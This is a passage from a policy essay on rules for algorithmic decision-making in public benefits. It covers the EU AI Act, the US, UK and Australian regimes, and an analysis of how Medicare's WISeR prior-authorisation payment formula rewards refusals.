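The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. The supplier must control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable data, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and make human oversight possible. The supplier's technical documentation must also state what the system is designed to optimise for and how much the different parameters matter, but the supplier doesn't have to show that this objective matches the purpose of the benefit.

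A public authority must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses such a system. It has to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and how it might harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what the authority will do if things go wrong. An official who does this honestly may discover something the objective leaves out, such as the rent a family can't pay while its benefit is suspended. The authority then notifies a regulator of the results but doesn't need its approval. The assessment would probably cover damage to a stream only if the damage affected someone's health or another right.

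These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act may not cover simple systems at all, because its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia

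The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the current rules for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or access to services. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train staff and offer a way to appeal. They must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit. The stated purpose can be narrow, such as faster permits. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced also listed serious environmental damage among the effects that triggered safeguards, but the new definition omits it.

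The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 governs one part of the objective specification, the evidence required before action. An agency may not cut off someone's benefits because of a computer match without first verifying the match and letting the person respond. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* cites the law but argues that such protections work only when somebody sues, which the people who lose benefits are often the least able to do.

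The UK relies more on disclosure. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, including the tool's purpose, data, risks and role in the decision. A good record lets readers identify the target and object to it, but a department can describe a bad proxy accurately and keep using it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement and ask for a person to intervene. HMRC's staff suspended Child Benefit manually, so those rights might not have covered the affected families.

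Australia's Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the idea at least in principle, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on it in late 2024 and early 2025, but no such general law appears to have followed. A narrower change to privacy law, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when software makes or substantially supports significant decisions about people. The commission's proposal would have revealed much more about the objective than this kind of disclosure, because any welfare lawyer could have compared the published averaging rule with the Act.

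### Medicare's WISeR contracts

Since January 2026, private technology companies have reviewed certain treatments for traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are 65 and over or disabled. The programme is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It runs in six states and began with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors either ask for approval before treatment or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. The companies use AI, but a clinician must confirm every refusal.

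The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has in effect given the companies two objectives. They must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, but they earn money only when they refuse. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the payment for each refusal that stands:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is what Medicare usually pays in that area for a visit that includes the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, so the company isn't paid for savings that would have happened anyway. America's farmland programme has no such adjustment. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed.

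For a treatment with a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 10%, a company with full marks for quality earns $2,250 by refusing the request and nothing by approving it. It also earns nothing for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if an appeal succeeds.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 such requests, of which 2,000 don't meet the coverage rules. The table compares a company that refuses only those 2,000 with one that also wrongly refuses 1,000 others. Doctors get 600 of the wrongful refusals overturned.

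| | Refuses only the 2,000 | Also wrongly refuses 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that stand | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Payment with the best quality score | $4.50 million | $5.40 million |
| Payment with the worst quality score | $4.05 million | $4.86 million |

Even with the worst quality score, the second company earns $360,000 more than an accurate company with the best score. If each of the 1,000 extra refusals and 600 resubmissions costs it $200 in clinicians' time, it still makes $40,000 more.

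The programme's exemption rule has a similar weakness. A doctor who makes at least ten requests and has 90% of them approved can skip the reviews for a year or more. But the company that decides the requests can't earn anything from an exempt doctor, and it can prevent an exemption by refusing two requests out of ten.

### Are the safeguards strong enough?

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections besides the clinician's review. CMS audits decisions and can withhold the company's payment or end its contract. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and discuss the case with a clinician. The company bears the cost of every resubmission but can be paid only once per patient for each treatment, which gives it some reason to get the first decision right.

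The threat of losing the contract is probably a stronger deterrent than the quality multiplier, but CMS has to detect the problem and decide to act. Recovering money after appeals is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because a doctor can use Medicare's formal appeals after a refusal only by first providing the treatment, billing for it and having the claim denied. A doctor who doesn't want to risk working unpaid may decide not to treat the patient, and the refusal then stands.

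The payment formula also omits the cost of any care the patient needs later. If Medicare doesn't cover a $1,000 injection and the patient then needs $1,500 of other care, Medicare loses money, but the company still gets its share of the supposed $1,000 saving. The patient's pain doesn't affect the payment unless it leads the doctor to resubmit or appeal.

CMS has a reasonable case for acting. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) argues that paying doctors for each service, as traditional Medicare does, rewards those who provide unnecessary ones. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, the head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, says the purpose is to protect patients from unscrupulous doctors, not to deny care.

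Paying for refusals is a poor remedy for the largest cost on the list, though. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, found that skin substitutes, used on severe wounds, made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that Medicare spent nationally on WISeR services in 2024. Their average price per service rose by 820% in five years, while use rose by 84%. In January 2026 CMS set a standard price of about $127 per square centimetre for most uses, compared with an average of $1,470 in 2024. It expected spending on skin substitutes to fall by nearly 90%, which would achieve most of the available saving without refusing anybody treatment.

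CMS's own actuary warned early on that the payment formula gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme. The US Government Accountability Office found in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Some members of Congress want to repeal the programme.

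### What WISeR has done so far

Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other WISeR services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services not yet subject to approval showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall. But Hannah Neprash, a co-author, acknowledged that the study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary.

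Internal records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS offer some clues. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request took 83. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in early 2026 CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems that included backlogs and patterns of refusals.

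High refusal rates don't prove that the payment formula caused them. Doctors were new to the paperwork, and some requests must have lacked documents. A month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would temporarily approve everything automatically. A company driven only by the formula would have been reluctant to do that, although it also needed a clinician for each refusal. CMS could learn much more by having independent clinicians review random samples of approvals and refusals without knowing which were which.

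CMS could also pay a flat fee per request. In the example, a fee of $450 would give the accurate company the same $4.5 million without rewarding refusals. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, and as they would expect, a profit-seeking company would approve everything because approvals need no clinician. CMS would have to deduct money for both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, in amounts large enough to matter.

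### Secrecy as a sign of a bad objective

Suppliers often say they can't reveal how a system works, because rivals would copy it or applicants would cheat. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, are suspicious of such claims. A principal-agent problem arises when someone hired to act for another pursues their own interests. Here the public is the principal, and the agency and its suppliers are the agents. Secrecy may protect a trade secret, but it may also hide a proxy that serves the agent better than the public.

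Cofone and Strandburg argue that legitimate reasons for secrecy are rarer than suppliers suggest. People can game a system only if its proxy is imperfect and they can easily change something it measures without becoming more deserving. A builder can split an application to game the system, but learning which target the county chose doesn't help anyone cheat. Trade secrecy is also a weak reason when a government pays for a custom-made system, because the contract already covers the cost of inventing it. It is a stronger reason for a product that the supplier sells to many customers.

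They propose starting with the error profile, meaning the rates of each type of error and how they are spread across groups. An agency can publish these rates without revealing the formula. If the rates are very uneven, the agency or supplier would have to explain why or disclose more. Suppose an audit of WISeR found that 15% of refusals were wrong but only 2% of approvals. The company might have a good explanation, but the payment formula would be an obvious alternative, and the burden of proof would be on the company.

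The proposal depends on what counts as an error. If auditors had checked Robodebt's debts against its averaging rule, they would have found almost no errors. Finding them required comparing the debts with payslips and the law. Some unevenness in errors is also legitimate, since an agency may reasonably tolerate more errors of the less harmful type. Cofone and Strandburg therefore make the presumption rebuttable and don't treat an uneven error profile as proof of wrongdoing.

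### Would these rules have caught earlier failures?

Michigan's automated fraud findings are a fair test of the Canadian directive. The state's unemployment agency let its software treat an unanswered questionnaire as evidence that a claimant had lied. The directive would have required the agency's lawyers to examine the plan from the concept stage, and a lawyer who saw the rule would probably have objected that silence doesn't prove an intent to deceive. The duty to monitor results would have given the agency a second chance to catch the error, since even a small sample would have revealed an error rate of about 85%.

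The impact level might have helped less than the legal review. At Level II, the software could still have accused people by itself. At Level III, an official would have made each finding, but 44% of the reviewed Michigan findings that involved a human were wrong. At that rate, about 17,700 of the 40,195 automated findings would still have been wrong, instead of some 34,000. The directive would therefore probably have caught the failure through the legal review, provided the agency listened to its lawyers, since Robodebt's officials carried on despite legal warnings.

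A rule like the American computer-matching law would have done more for the families who lost Child Benefit in HMRC's first rollout. HMRC would have had to verify each travel match and give the family time to answer before it stopped any payments. Most entitled families would probably have kept their benefit without interruption. They would still have had to answer HMRC's letter, because the American law doesn't require an agency to choose a better proxy.
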